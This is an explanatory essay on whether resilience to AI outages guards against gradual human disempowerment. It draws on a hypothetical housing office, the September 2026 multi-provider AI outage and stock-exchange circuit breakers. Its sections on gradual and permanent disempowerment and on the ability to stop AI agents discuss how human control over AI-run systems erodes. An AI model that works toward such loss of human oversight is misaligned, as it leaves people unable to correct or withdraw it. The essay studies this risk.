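# Does resilience to AI outages protect against gradual disempowerment?

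## Outages and gradual loss of human influence

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over societal systems (economies, states, cultures) as AI replaces human labour and judgement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, introduced the idea. The systems keep working throughout, and no AI has to escape, rebel or suddenly take over. Outage-focused resilience means measures that keep a service running, or restore it quickly, when a component fails suddenly. Engineers developed these measures for power cuts, broken disks and cyberattacks, and firms now apply them to AI. It is unclear whether they also protect against gradual disempowerment. A society that can manage without AI during a short outage may find it easier to refuse AI permanently, or it may consider AI safer and rely on it more.

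A hypothetical city office with forty caseworkers hands the assessment of housing benefit claims to an AI system. One day in the first year, the system stops responding for three hours. Claimants wait, the caseworkers use paper forms, and the head of the office writes an incident report the next day. Everyone knows that the system failed, when the failure began and when it ended.

Now suppose the system runs for ten years without a fault. Its assessments are quick and accurate. The office does not replace caseworkers who retire, and none of the six who remain has ever decided a claim from the documents alone. The head of the office still has the legal power to overturn any assessment. In the tenth year she wants to use it, because she thinks the rules treat families in temporary housing too harshly. She cannot tell which assessments would change, her staff cannot work out an alternative,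 and stopping the system would leave thousands of rents unpaid. She lets the matter drop, and because the system never failed, there is no outage to report.

Risk researchers tend to treat sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does. Resilience planners have mostly had sudden outages in mind, and the AI outage of 3 September 2026 is a recent example.

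### What the tools of resilience require

NIST, the US standards institute, describes cyber resiliency as the capability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to trouble. The stated purpose is to reduce the risk of depending on computer systems. That risk can fall even if the dependence stays the same or grows.

A fallback is a second way of performing a function when the first fails. In the housing office, it could be the paper forms and the people who know how to fill them in, or another machine, such as a plain program that applies the benefit tables. Redundancy means keeping spare components ready, such as a second server with the same model. Provider diversity spreads the work over several AI models or suppliers, so that one failure does not stop the service. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or limits a process when a measured quantity crosses a set value.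 In a drill, staff switch to the fallback on purpose to find out whether it works.

In the software circuit breaker described in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, a program counts its failed calls to another service. After too many failures, the breaker opens and further calls fail immediately, which gives the service time to recover. When a timer runs out, the breaker lets a few calls through as a test. If they succeed, it resets the count to zero and allows normal traffic again, on the assumption that somebody has fixed the fault.

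British financial regulators apply similar reasoning to whole firms. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains that a bank must name its important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, which is the maximum tolerable disruption. The bank must then list the resources each service depends on and show that it would stay within tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario.

These measures all depend on a recognisable failure and a normal state to return to. The breaker trips after counting failed calls, and staff switch to paper when they notice that the screen is blank. A drill ends when the staff turn the AI back on, and the bank passes its test by getting back to where it was before the disruption. In the ten-year story, no calls fail, and the normal state is itself the problem because nobody can overrule the system. A recovery plan that worked perfectly would restore that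 state.

Shelby addresses part of this difficulty. He describes a credit-scoring model whose applicants gradually change. The model still scores every application on time, but its scores get worse, so the service is "continuously available and continuously wrong". He proposes extending the tolerance to cover correctness as well as availability, by watching for drift in the inputs, checking outputs against test cases, and deciding in advance how much error counts as failure. These measures would catch a housing system that had begun to misjudge claims, but not the one above, which still judges them well by the standard the council set in the first year, even though no one is able to change that standard any more.

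### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures mostly deliver what people want, but that nothing in the nature of these systems guarantees this. They call the fit between a system and human wishes "alignment", a word that AI researchers more often apply to a single model. People maintain this fit explicitly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. They also maintain it implicitly, without anyone intending it, because the systems cannot run without people. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far, and soldiers can refuse orders. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of output, so firms largely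 pay people to make things for people. Culture is limited in a similar way, because ideas that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear with those communities. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Both channels weaken as AI takes over the work. A strike achieves little at a firm that can run without the strikers. People who earn less have less influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are skilled or content. Where a system already rewards something bad for people, AI will pursue that reward more effectively than people did. The systems also affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for rules that let them replace more. If the economy, the state and culture all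 shift this way, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe, even if no single dramatic event causes it.

The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which draws its revenue from oil or similar rents and so can neglect its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a "token tax" on AI, relies heavily on this comparison. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is plainly untrue of the two Gulf states. But the Gulf states may be the better illustration, because their citizens live comfortably while having rather little say in government.

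Competition drives the process. Delegating a task or decision to an AI system saves money and time, so a firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that does not. States face the same pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over some kind of work, students stop training for it and employers stop paying for the training. Skills can then decline before the AI arrives, weakening any fallback that relies on skilled people.

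The argument for gradual disempowerment does not depend on malfunctions, since human influence can decline while every AI system does exactly what its operators specified. Its most disputable step is the claim that people who are no longer needed will become powerless. Researchers have barely begun to measure the decline, though *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects the thesis to individual conversations with AI assistants.

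In the milder form of gradual disempowerment, called relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may well grow richer, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. The loss is hard to see because growth is strong, crime is low and public services are efficient. In the harsher form, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. A resilience planner would eventually recognise absolute disempowerment as a shortage of food or power. Relative disempowerment would look like success by every measure the planner tracks, and by the time it became absolute, the people affected might have no way to insist on repairs.

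Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one social system to correct another, such as the state to correct the economy, can shift the problem instead of solving it. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by distributing the proceeds. People can eat, but they now depend on state payments, whereas the state used to depend on their taxes. The economic problem has become a political one, because the government has gained power over its citizens. Regulating AI-made culture carries a similar risk, because it gives the state power over what people read and think. Giving voters more power over the state would leave the state more exposed to AI's effects on culture.

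Resilience measures could also shift burdens, although Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss this case. Suppose the housing office worries about relying on its single supplier and signs contracts with three. It then needs software to divide the work among them and compare their answers. No one company can dictate terms to the office, so it gains real bargaining power over its suppliers, but it is even less able to manage without AI than before.

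### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues sort possible interventions into four categories. The first is to measure AI's influence, such as the share of output attributable to AI, counted separately from labour and capital, or the share of major corporate decisions made by AI. The second is to prevent AI from gaining too much influence, by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, or taxing AI revenues and spending the money on human participation. The third is to strengthen human influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI outputs that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. The last, "system-wide alignment", is mainly a research programme into how a whole civilisation of people and machines could stay responsive to human wishes.

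Some of these proposals resemble resilience work. The measurement proposals include early-warning indicators and a search for tipping points, and building a circuit breaker would require a known tipping point. However, Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point, so nobody can say what a normal reading is. Mandatory human oversight resembles a manual fallback if the overseers do real work rather than just sign off. "Making institutions more robust to human obsolescence" uses the language of resilience, but the proposal is only one line long. The proposals don't include spare providers or recovery drills, which makes sense if the danger comes from services that keep running.

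They also expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a restriction gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it. A human fallback is vulnerable for the same reason. Cutting thirty-four extra caseworkers, kept on for a failure that has not happened in ten years, is an obvious way to save money. *Position* urges governments to pass the token tax before they lose all incentive to do so. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

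### When the loss becomes permanent

Fallbacks may have a role beyond outages under an October 2026 definition of permanent disempowerment. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence alone does not qualify, nor does temporary delegation or a temporary interruption of control.

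A fallback could matter for the second condition, dependence, which here means that withdrawing AI would be so disruptive that people will not do it. The head of the housing office had the right to withdraw the system, but her office could not manage without it. Had she kept twenty practised caseworkers, she could have withdrawn it and got through a slow, unpleasant winter, and the supplier would have known that. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested procedures make an AI system easier to interrupt. They focus on whether people can reverse a delegation in practice, whatever rights they hold on paper. They add that, for gradual disempowerment, these protections may have to be in place well before any crisis.

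Because the definition requires the loss of influence to be permanent, nobody could confirm that it had been met. Failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. In practice, one can only ask whether recovery is getting harder, and the cost of running a service without AI is a fair measure of that.

Some fallbacks do not make it easier to return to working without AI. Sienicki and Sienicki note that redundancy may preserve essential services during a shutdown, but extra copies of the hazardous process make that process harder to interrupt. A second AI supplier helps an office replace the first, but does not help it work without AI. Shelby calls a manual fallback "fictional" when the process is documented but the staff have left or lost the skill to carry it out. His example is a bank that uses an AI assistant for customer queries and keeps a staffed contact centre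 as a backup. The temptation to shrink the contact centre until it could no longer handle the load is a greater danger than the assistant failing, and nothing visible happens when the centre becomes too small.

The law does little to reduce this temptation. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on how to halt AI agents, finds that current rules on emergency operations and recovery do not require anyone to be able to deliver a service without AI. The EU's AI Act provides only that robustness "may" come from redundancy, which "may" include backup plans. The article proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a duty to sustain essential services during an AI-related interruption. As worded, this duty covers only interruptions, so an institution could meet it with a second machine instead of people, which would not preserve human influence.

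### Three parts of human influence

Comparing outages with gradual disempowerment requires dividing human influence into three parts: the choice of a goal, the ability to achieve it, and the reason others should go along with the choice. The first two come from *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and criticizes most writing on loss of control for never defining control. That definition doesn't include the third part, which is needed to account for gradual disempowerment.

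Operating capacity is the skill, staff and tools to run a function without AI. The housing office lost it as its team of caseworkers shrank from forty to six. Decision authority is the recognised right to overrule, stop or redirect an AI system. The head of the office still has that, though it may be of little use. Leverage is the bargaining power people have because an institution needs their work, money or consent. The forty caseworkers could have brought the office to a halt by refusing to apply a cruel rule, but claimants would hardly notice if the remaining six refused.

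A manual fallback directly affects operating capacity. It affects authority less directly, by making the right to stop the system more useful, since the office can cope without it. Its effect on leverage is doubtful, because the office needs standby staff only during outages and they are an expense the rest of the time. Chin and colleagues also insist that control is relative to a particular person or group. A fallback might preserve the office head's influence over her supplier while giving claimants no more say than before.

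### Three possible answers

Resilience to AI outages may help protect against gradual disempowerment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that in an emergency, if society can bear the loss of AI services, decision makers are more likely to take bold action when containing a dangerous system will itself do harm. This reasoning extends fairly naturally to gradual disempowerment, since a city that can run its housing office by hand can threaten to stop using AI there. But a city whose AI has worked well for ten years lacks the reason to act that an emergency would provide.

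A second answer is that resilience is irrelevant, because people lose influence in ways that outage plans don't address. Workers lose leverage when employers stop needing them, however many backup servers the employers own. Officials can lose authority simply by deferring to AI systems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a "legitimacy paradox" in which a decision by a system with a stated objective looks more neutral than the same decision by an official with opinions, and looks most trustworthy in matters too complex for people to check. On that account, the head of the housing office would defer to the system even if she had forty caseworkers.

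The third answer is that resilience entrenches dependence. Each outage that a backup prevents is one reason fewer to keep people in practice. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put this into a mathematical model. Let H be human skill and D the share of work delegated to AI, both running from 0 to 1. Skill changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which happens only on the share of work that people still do themselves, at a speed set by α. The second represents forgetting, at a speed set by β. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, allows people to relearn from almost nothing. In a companion equation, delegation grows whenever AI is more capable than people, and grows faster when others are delegating too. In the simulations, occasional AI failures leave people with 2.7 times as much skill, and a rule that people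 do 20 per cent of tasks unaided preserves 92 per cent more skill than the baseline. If that is right, provider diversity reduces skill by removing the interruptions that keep people in practice, while drills, often part of the same resilience plan, increase it by restoring practice.

The figures deserve little weight because Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate in each of four fields to a single observed decline, and their test on international school results uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Their claim about irreversibility also needs correcting. They estimate that recovery from complete dependence takes roughly 1/(αε), a hundred times the basic learning time of 1/α, but this assumes that relearning stays as slow as it is at the very start. In their own equation, with delegation at zero, skill rises from nothing to half its maximum in about 4.6 times 1/α, because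 regained skill speeds up further learning. The trap in the model comes mostly from the other equation, in which people keep delegating nearly everything while AI performs better, and so never begin the practice that would restore their skill.

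## The AI outage of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, three of the most widely used AI services failed at overlapping times: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Grok, from SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI. Outages at one provider are common, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once, as Walker noted during the outage in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). A growing number of businesses keep one of these services as the backup for another, so the overlapping failures tested provider diversity almost as directly as a deliberate drill would have.

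### What failed and when

Claude was the first to show errors, at about 13:23 UTC (9:23 a.m. in New York), according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) shows that Anthropic opened an incident three minutes later and identified the cause at 13:41. The other times below come from Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026). An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. Claude Code and Codex are tools that write software.

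| | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident opened (UTC) | 13:26 | 13:30 | 14:43 |
| Trouble over (UTC) | 16:16 | 17:07 | 16:55 |
| What failed | Website, API, Claude Code, Cowork | Website, mobile apps, API in two US regions | 15 parts of ChatGPT, 4 parts of Codex |
| Company's explanation | "Infrastructure issue" | Outage at its Memphis computing centre | Routing error |

Ticong calculates that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from 14:43 to 16:16. Few users can have lost access to all three for that long, because all but two Claude models had recovered by 15:25, 51 minutes before the overlap ended. Anthropic never listed its smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, among those affected, and The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) adds that many sessions already under way survived.

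The timing of OpenAI's outage is unclear. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes a routing error that engineers fixed at around 15:17, followed by more errors. The log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) starts only at 14:58, which would reduce the overlap to 78 minutes. Google's Gemini may also have had problems between about 14:45 and 15:15, but Google posted no incident.

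Users mostly complained and waited. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, puts the complaints about ChatGPT at over 35,000 in the United States alone. Users usually try another AI during an outage, but that was hard to do on 3 September. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* described increased activity at Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot when ChatGPT failed in June 2026. During a Grok outage that Android Authority covered, the error message ended with "Please try a different model."

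Duke University provides ChatGPT to its staff and students, and Duke IT's *AI* (2026) records the university's notices about the outage hour by hour. The IT office posted its first notice, about OpenAI, at 15:11 UTC. It added Claude at 15:29, two hours after Claude began to fail. In the notices, the office said that the supplier was working on the problem and told users where to ask for help, but it didn't suggest a way of working without AI. Perhaps nobody needed one for a single morning. The Slovenian magazine Monitor observed in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) that the world had, surprisingly, not stopped. It also joked that when Claude goes down "we" have to write our own code again, which assumes that programmers still can.

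### The search for a common cause

A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly separate systems fail for the same reason. Nobody has established that the three services failed for the same reason on 3 September.

A shared cause is at least plausible for the Claude and Grok outages. Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis from SpaceX for a reported $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). SpaceXAI reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its compute partners as well as to Grok's users (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Claude and Grok also began failing within minutes of each other. But Anthropic has named no outside supplier, and neither company has publicly connected the two failures.

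ChatGPT's outage is harder to connect to the other two, because it began more than an hour later and OpenAI blamed its own routing error. Tauschek mentions that failures can spread even between companies that share no equipment. When one service stops, its users and their software switch to another and overload it. He offers this only as a possible explanation, and says the outages may also have been unrelated.

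Coincidence is more plausible than it may seem, because AI companies often report partial faults. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026) counts 55 official incidents at Anthropic that month, lasting 282 hours in total, and 23 at OpenAI, lasting 80 hours. If each company's incidents came one at a time and fell at random, both companies would have had an incident open at the same time for about 34 of the month's 672 hours. But most of those incidents were minor, and IsDown found none that month for Grok's maker, so a triple failure on the scale of 3 September would still be a considerable coincidence.

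Engineers have traced other failures of supposedly separate services to a shared cause. Tauschek recounts that in June 2025 Google Cloud copied a faulty settings update around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, a different company that helps run much of the web, then lost several services because one of its storage systems relied on outside storage that had failed along with Google Cloud. A customer who had bought from both companies to be safe would have lost services from both. In October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud disrupted ChatGPT, Snapchat and Slack at the same time.

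### Ookla's count of bad days

Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports the best-known figures on whether such failures are becoming more frequent. They come from Ookla, a company that measures internet performance. Ookla analysed 471 days of American data (1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026) from Downdetector, a website where people report that a service is not working. The data contain 3.72 million reports about four AI assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot) and two cloud companies. Ookla calls a day "high-signal" for a service if that service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports over the period.

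Across the four assistants, high-signal days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 16 in the fourth and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day when two assistants fail counts twice.

Much of the rise comes from Claude, which accounts for 39 of the 51 high-signal days in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 because it had far fewer users, so its median reflects a smaller service than the one people were using in 2026. If an ordinary day in 2026 brought five times the median number of reports, a day only twice as bad as ordinary would count as high-signal. ChatGPT shows the opposite effect. It had four of the five largest days in the data, with roughly 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but only two high-signal days in the first quarter of 2026. The assistants other than Claude had 12 high-signal days in that quarter, up from at most 6 a year earlier,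 but these numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

The companies' own incident records offer a partial check. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) counts 24 incidents at Anthropic and 14 at OpenAI for January, and both figures rose sharply in February. Two months are too few to establish a trend, but Claude clearly did have problems that winter.

Downdetector also counts people who complain, not minutes of failure. This makes it less suitable for measuring reliability but may make it more useful for measuring dependence, since people complain about losing a service only if they were relying on it. Ookla's figures reflect both, so they don't show how much of the rise comes from worse service and how much from people who now notice when the service stops.

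### How automatic switching works

The standard remedy is automatic switching between suppliers, which engineers call failover. Suppose the housing office's software uses a model from supplier A and the office also has a contract with supplier B. A gateway, a small program that can reach both suppliers, sits between the office's software and the models. It sends each claim to A, and if A returns an error or doesn't answer within a fixed time, it sends the claim to B. After several failures, a mechanism called a circuit breaker sends all claims to B until A recovers, and if everything works, nobody in the office notices that A failed.

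Switching to a backup model often takes preparation. Tauschek warns against assuming that models are interchangeable and advises firms to test the backup on real work, since the same instructions can produce different results. Ticong points out that software tied to one supplier cannot switch to another unless someone has set this up beforehand. The backup also needs enough capacity for the extra traffic.

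The gain on paper is enormous. Take a provider that is available 99.5 per cent of the time, so that the share of time it is down, u, is 0.005. A year has 8,760 hours:

One provider: u × 8,760 = 43.8 hours a year

Two independent providers, both down at once: u² × 8,760 = 0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes

The second line multiplies the two probabilities, which is legitimate only if one provider's failure makes the other's no more likely. Now let a fraction β of each provider's downtime come from a cause that stops both. That shared part goes straight into the total, and only the remainder gets the benefit of multiplication:

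[βu + ((1 − β)u)²] × 8,760

With β at one tenth, shared failures account for 4.38 hours of joint downtime and coincidental overlaps add about 11 minutes, for a total of roughly 4.6 hours. A fairly modest shared cause therefore makes joint downtime about twenty times longer than it would be if the failures were independent. Adding a third provider with the same shared tenth would remove only those 11 minutes. To reduce the downtime further, a firm would have to find out what its suppliers have in common, which they seldom publish.

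The 99.5 per cent is an illustration, and the formula assumes instant switching to a backup with unlimited capacity. Three fully independent providers, each available 99.5 per cent of the time, would all be down together for about four seconds a year. The real providers were all down together for up to 93 minutes in one morning, so either their failures are linked or 99.5 per cent is too high an estimate of their availability, and quite possibly both.

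Providers also switch traffic between regions within their own systems. On 19 July 2026, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, OpenAI lost a regional database during maintenance, and its automatic switching moved too little traffic. Engineers rerouted the rest by hand and restored service 19 minutes later. Four days afterwards, an infrastructure supplier's maintenance error cut off a region. OpenAI says that its engineers moved traffic away, and that the supplier's automatic defences against attack then caused a second wave of failures, which people had to resolve together. The remedies OpenAI announced included wider regional failover, more automated help with steering traffic, and more practice at recovering from the loss of a region. These measures are sensible, but they also mean that the engineers who rescued the service in July should have to step in less often.

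### What switching does to human influence

The same thing happens on a larger scale among customers. With a single provider at 99.5 per cent, the housing office loses its AI for about 44 hours a year, including about ten working hours if the office is open forty hours a week. During those ten hours the staff either wait or use paper forms. Two independent providers with perfect switching reduce the ten hours to three minutes. If the providers share a tenth of their downtime, about an hour remains. The better the switching works, the less time anyone spends working without AI. When A fails, control of the claims passes to B, another AI, rather than to a caseworker.

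Skill fades through disuse, but the amount of practice lost is small. Ten hours is about half of one per cent of a working year, whereas the rule that preserved skill in Park and colleagues' simulations required people to do 20 per cent of tasks unaided. Outages this short would not keep a caseworker competent even if she worked through all of them.

The effect on budgets is probably larger. A manager who expects to lose ten working hours a year has some reason to keep the forms up to date and employ people who can use them, while one who expects to lose three minutes has hardly any. Protection can increase reliance on the thing protected, as it does when towns build behind levees. The manager may also overestimate her protection. If she cut her staff because she expected 13 minutes of joint failure in the year, and the true figure is 4.6 hours, she has given up operating capacity that she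 still needs.

She keeps her formal authority to make decisions, but switching to B doesn't help her use it, because the office set up B to assess claims the same way as A.

### The case for several suppliers

Provider diversity works well against one threat to human influence. A customer who can switch suppliers in an afternoon has bargaining power long before anything breaks. If supplier A changed its model and made the housing assessments harsher, the head of the office could drop A and lose nothing. This is a real form of control over AI that a city with one supplier and no trained staff would lack.

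Anthropic's own position illustrates what a customer without alternatives would face, because it rents machines from SpaceX, a competitor's parent company, which may take them back. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX kept the right to end the Memphis deal early, with enough notice, because it might one day need the computing power.

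The same arrangement limits the leverage of everyone further down. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that renting out AI computing brought in more than half of SpaceX's total income. An office can use the competition between Claude, Gemini and Grok to bargain over the price of a model, but all three suppliers depend to some degree on SpaceX. The caseworkers gain no leverage from this competition, because their work is no harder to replace when three companies offer to do it.

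### Outages as a source of information

Another argument for outages, rather than protection from them, is that they reveal dependence nobody had noticed. Tauschek recalls that when part of Amazon's cloud failed in February 2017, Amazon discovered that the console for its status page relied on the part that had failed. Recovery took more than four hours because the failed systems had been so reliable that nobody had fully restarted them in years.

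In *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, Cornelißen (2026) applies this to offices. When a ticket system fails, a team can carry on and enter the details later, but when an AI service fails, a team that has built its way of working around it has to stop part of its work. He suggests that teams use the September outage to ask which tasks really stopped and which only became unpleasant.

A three-hour outage gives only a partial answer to that question. Almost any work can wait three hours, so a team that simply waited learned little about whether it could manage for a month. An outage also reveals a lack of operating capacity much more readily than a loss of leverage or authority. Still, a morning's disruption would have been useful in the tenth year of the housing office's story. The head of the office would have found out that none of her six caseworkers could decide a claim from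 the documents, at a time when she might still have hired someone who could. If the office had switched smoothly to a backup system, the outage would not have revealed this.

Institutions notice AI outages when they happen. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its automatically written entry, *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), classed the September outage as direct harm to people's ability to use the services. The monitor would have had no entry for the housing office's ten uneventful years.

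### What changed afterwards

Three months later, there is little evidence that organisations changed how they work. The response to the outage was mainly advice, which does not show that anyone acted on it. Most of the advice was about switching between AI systems more effectively. Cornelißen recommends a model that runs on the firm's own hardware, which would be more independent of the big providers but is still an AI. He also thinks that three hours of failure do not justify rebuilding anything, and on the evidence of that morning he is right. Tauschek gives people a larger role. He wants firms to sort their AI work by importance and accepts that some of it must go back to a manual process when the model fails. He also advises keeping ordinary search tools and ways of writing software without AI agents.

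Ticong proposes a test that any office could run on a quiet day. The office removes its main model for a while and checks whether employees can finish the same task through the fallback, which is a second AI. Removing the second AI as well would show whether employees could still do the work without AI.

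## Trading halts on stock exchanges

American stock exchanges have had circuit breakers since 1988, and computer programs have since taken over much of the trading that the breakers interrupt. A halt stops trading and gives people some minutes to think, whereas an office that switches from one AI supplier to another keeps working.

### From the 1987 crash to the present rules

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6 per cent. Some of the heaviest selling came from portfolio insurers, who tried to protect pension funds by selling more as prices fell. The system that carried orders to the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was overloaded, communication lines jammed, and trading in many shares stopped without any plan. The *Brady Report* (1988), by a presidential task force, described these breakdowns as a kind of circuit breaker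 and argued for planned ones instead. It said a halt would give firms time to settle debts and check that everyone was solvent, and would show buyers where sellers outnumbered them.

The task force also hoped that halts would make traders more cautious between crises. Portfolio insurance relied on an "illusion of liquidity", the belief that a fund can sell huge amounts in a short time. If everyone knew that trading would stop in a crash, fewer funds would plan to rely on selling during one.

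The first rules stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400, which were then falls of 12 and 19 per cent. As share prices rose, the same point falls became smaller in percentage terms. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 350 points, but when the Dow reached it on 27 October 1997, it had fallen only 4.5 per cent. Trading stopped for half an hour. After it resumed, the Dow took 24 minutes to reach the second threshold, at 550 points, which closed the market for the day. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), made up of the heads of the Treasury, the central bank and two market regulators, concluded that the markets had been coping and had not needed a halt. Its staff thought that fear of an early close may have sped up the selling. The exchanges then adopted thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

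Those thresholds were too high to halt trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that a trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and left the job to an algorithm. The algorithm sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so heavier trading made it sell faster. Some shares sold for a single cent, but the Dow fell only about 9 per cent before rebounding within minutes, short of the 10 per cent fall that would have stopped trading.

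The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the current rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American share trading, approved in 2012. All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. From 3:25 p.m. only the last threshold applies. Because the baseline resets each day, a market that lost 1 per cent a day for months would never trigger these halts. A separate system, Limit Up-Limit Down, covers single shares. According to CertFuel, an exam-preparation site, it sets a band around each share's average price over the last five minutes and halts trading in that share if the price moves outside it.

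### The halts of March 2020

The market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The falls in the table are measured from the previous trading day's close.

| Date | Index down 7% (New York time) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
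| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

A computer checks the index every second and, when the index has fallen 7 per cent, sends the messages that stop trading in more than 9,000 shares. At CME, the Chicago futures exchange, staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later, after some 4,400 more contracts had traded. After 15 minutes, each share's home exchange held an auction to match the waiting orders at a single price, and ordinary trading resumed. Every share in the S&P 500 had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

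The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and had apparently calmed the market, since quoted prices fluctuated less after reopening. But the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, were reviewing their own rules, and prices might have settled without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, which uses a comparison group, found that just after reopening, prices moved more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but traders also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

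The index fell further after every halt, but the pandemic was real news about what companies were worth, so the falls don't mean the halts failed. Hui Chen, an economist quoted by MIT Sloan, asked whether it had been necessary to pause the market so often during such a shock.

### The magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within days. A 5 per cent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts of 4 and 7 January failed to steady the market and added to volatility and speculation.

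A likely reason is the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so bring it closer. An investor who holds more shares than she wants to be stuck with could wait if the market were going to stay open, but when it is about to close, she and everyone else in her position have to sell now.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, compare a model market that has a breaker with one that has none. With the breaker, price swings grow sharply as the market nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. A textbook formula, much simpler than their model, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let d be the distance left to the threshold, and σ the standard deviation of the index's movement over the rest of the day. If the index wanders at random with no trend, the chance that it touches the threshold before the close is

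P = 2Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the index is down 5 per cent and the threshold is at 7, so that d is 2. If σ is also 2, the chance of a halt is 32 per cent. If nervous selling raises σ to 3, the chance rises to about 50 per cent, although no bad news has arrived.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading serves to share risk and how much is irrational speculation (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?*, 2023).

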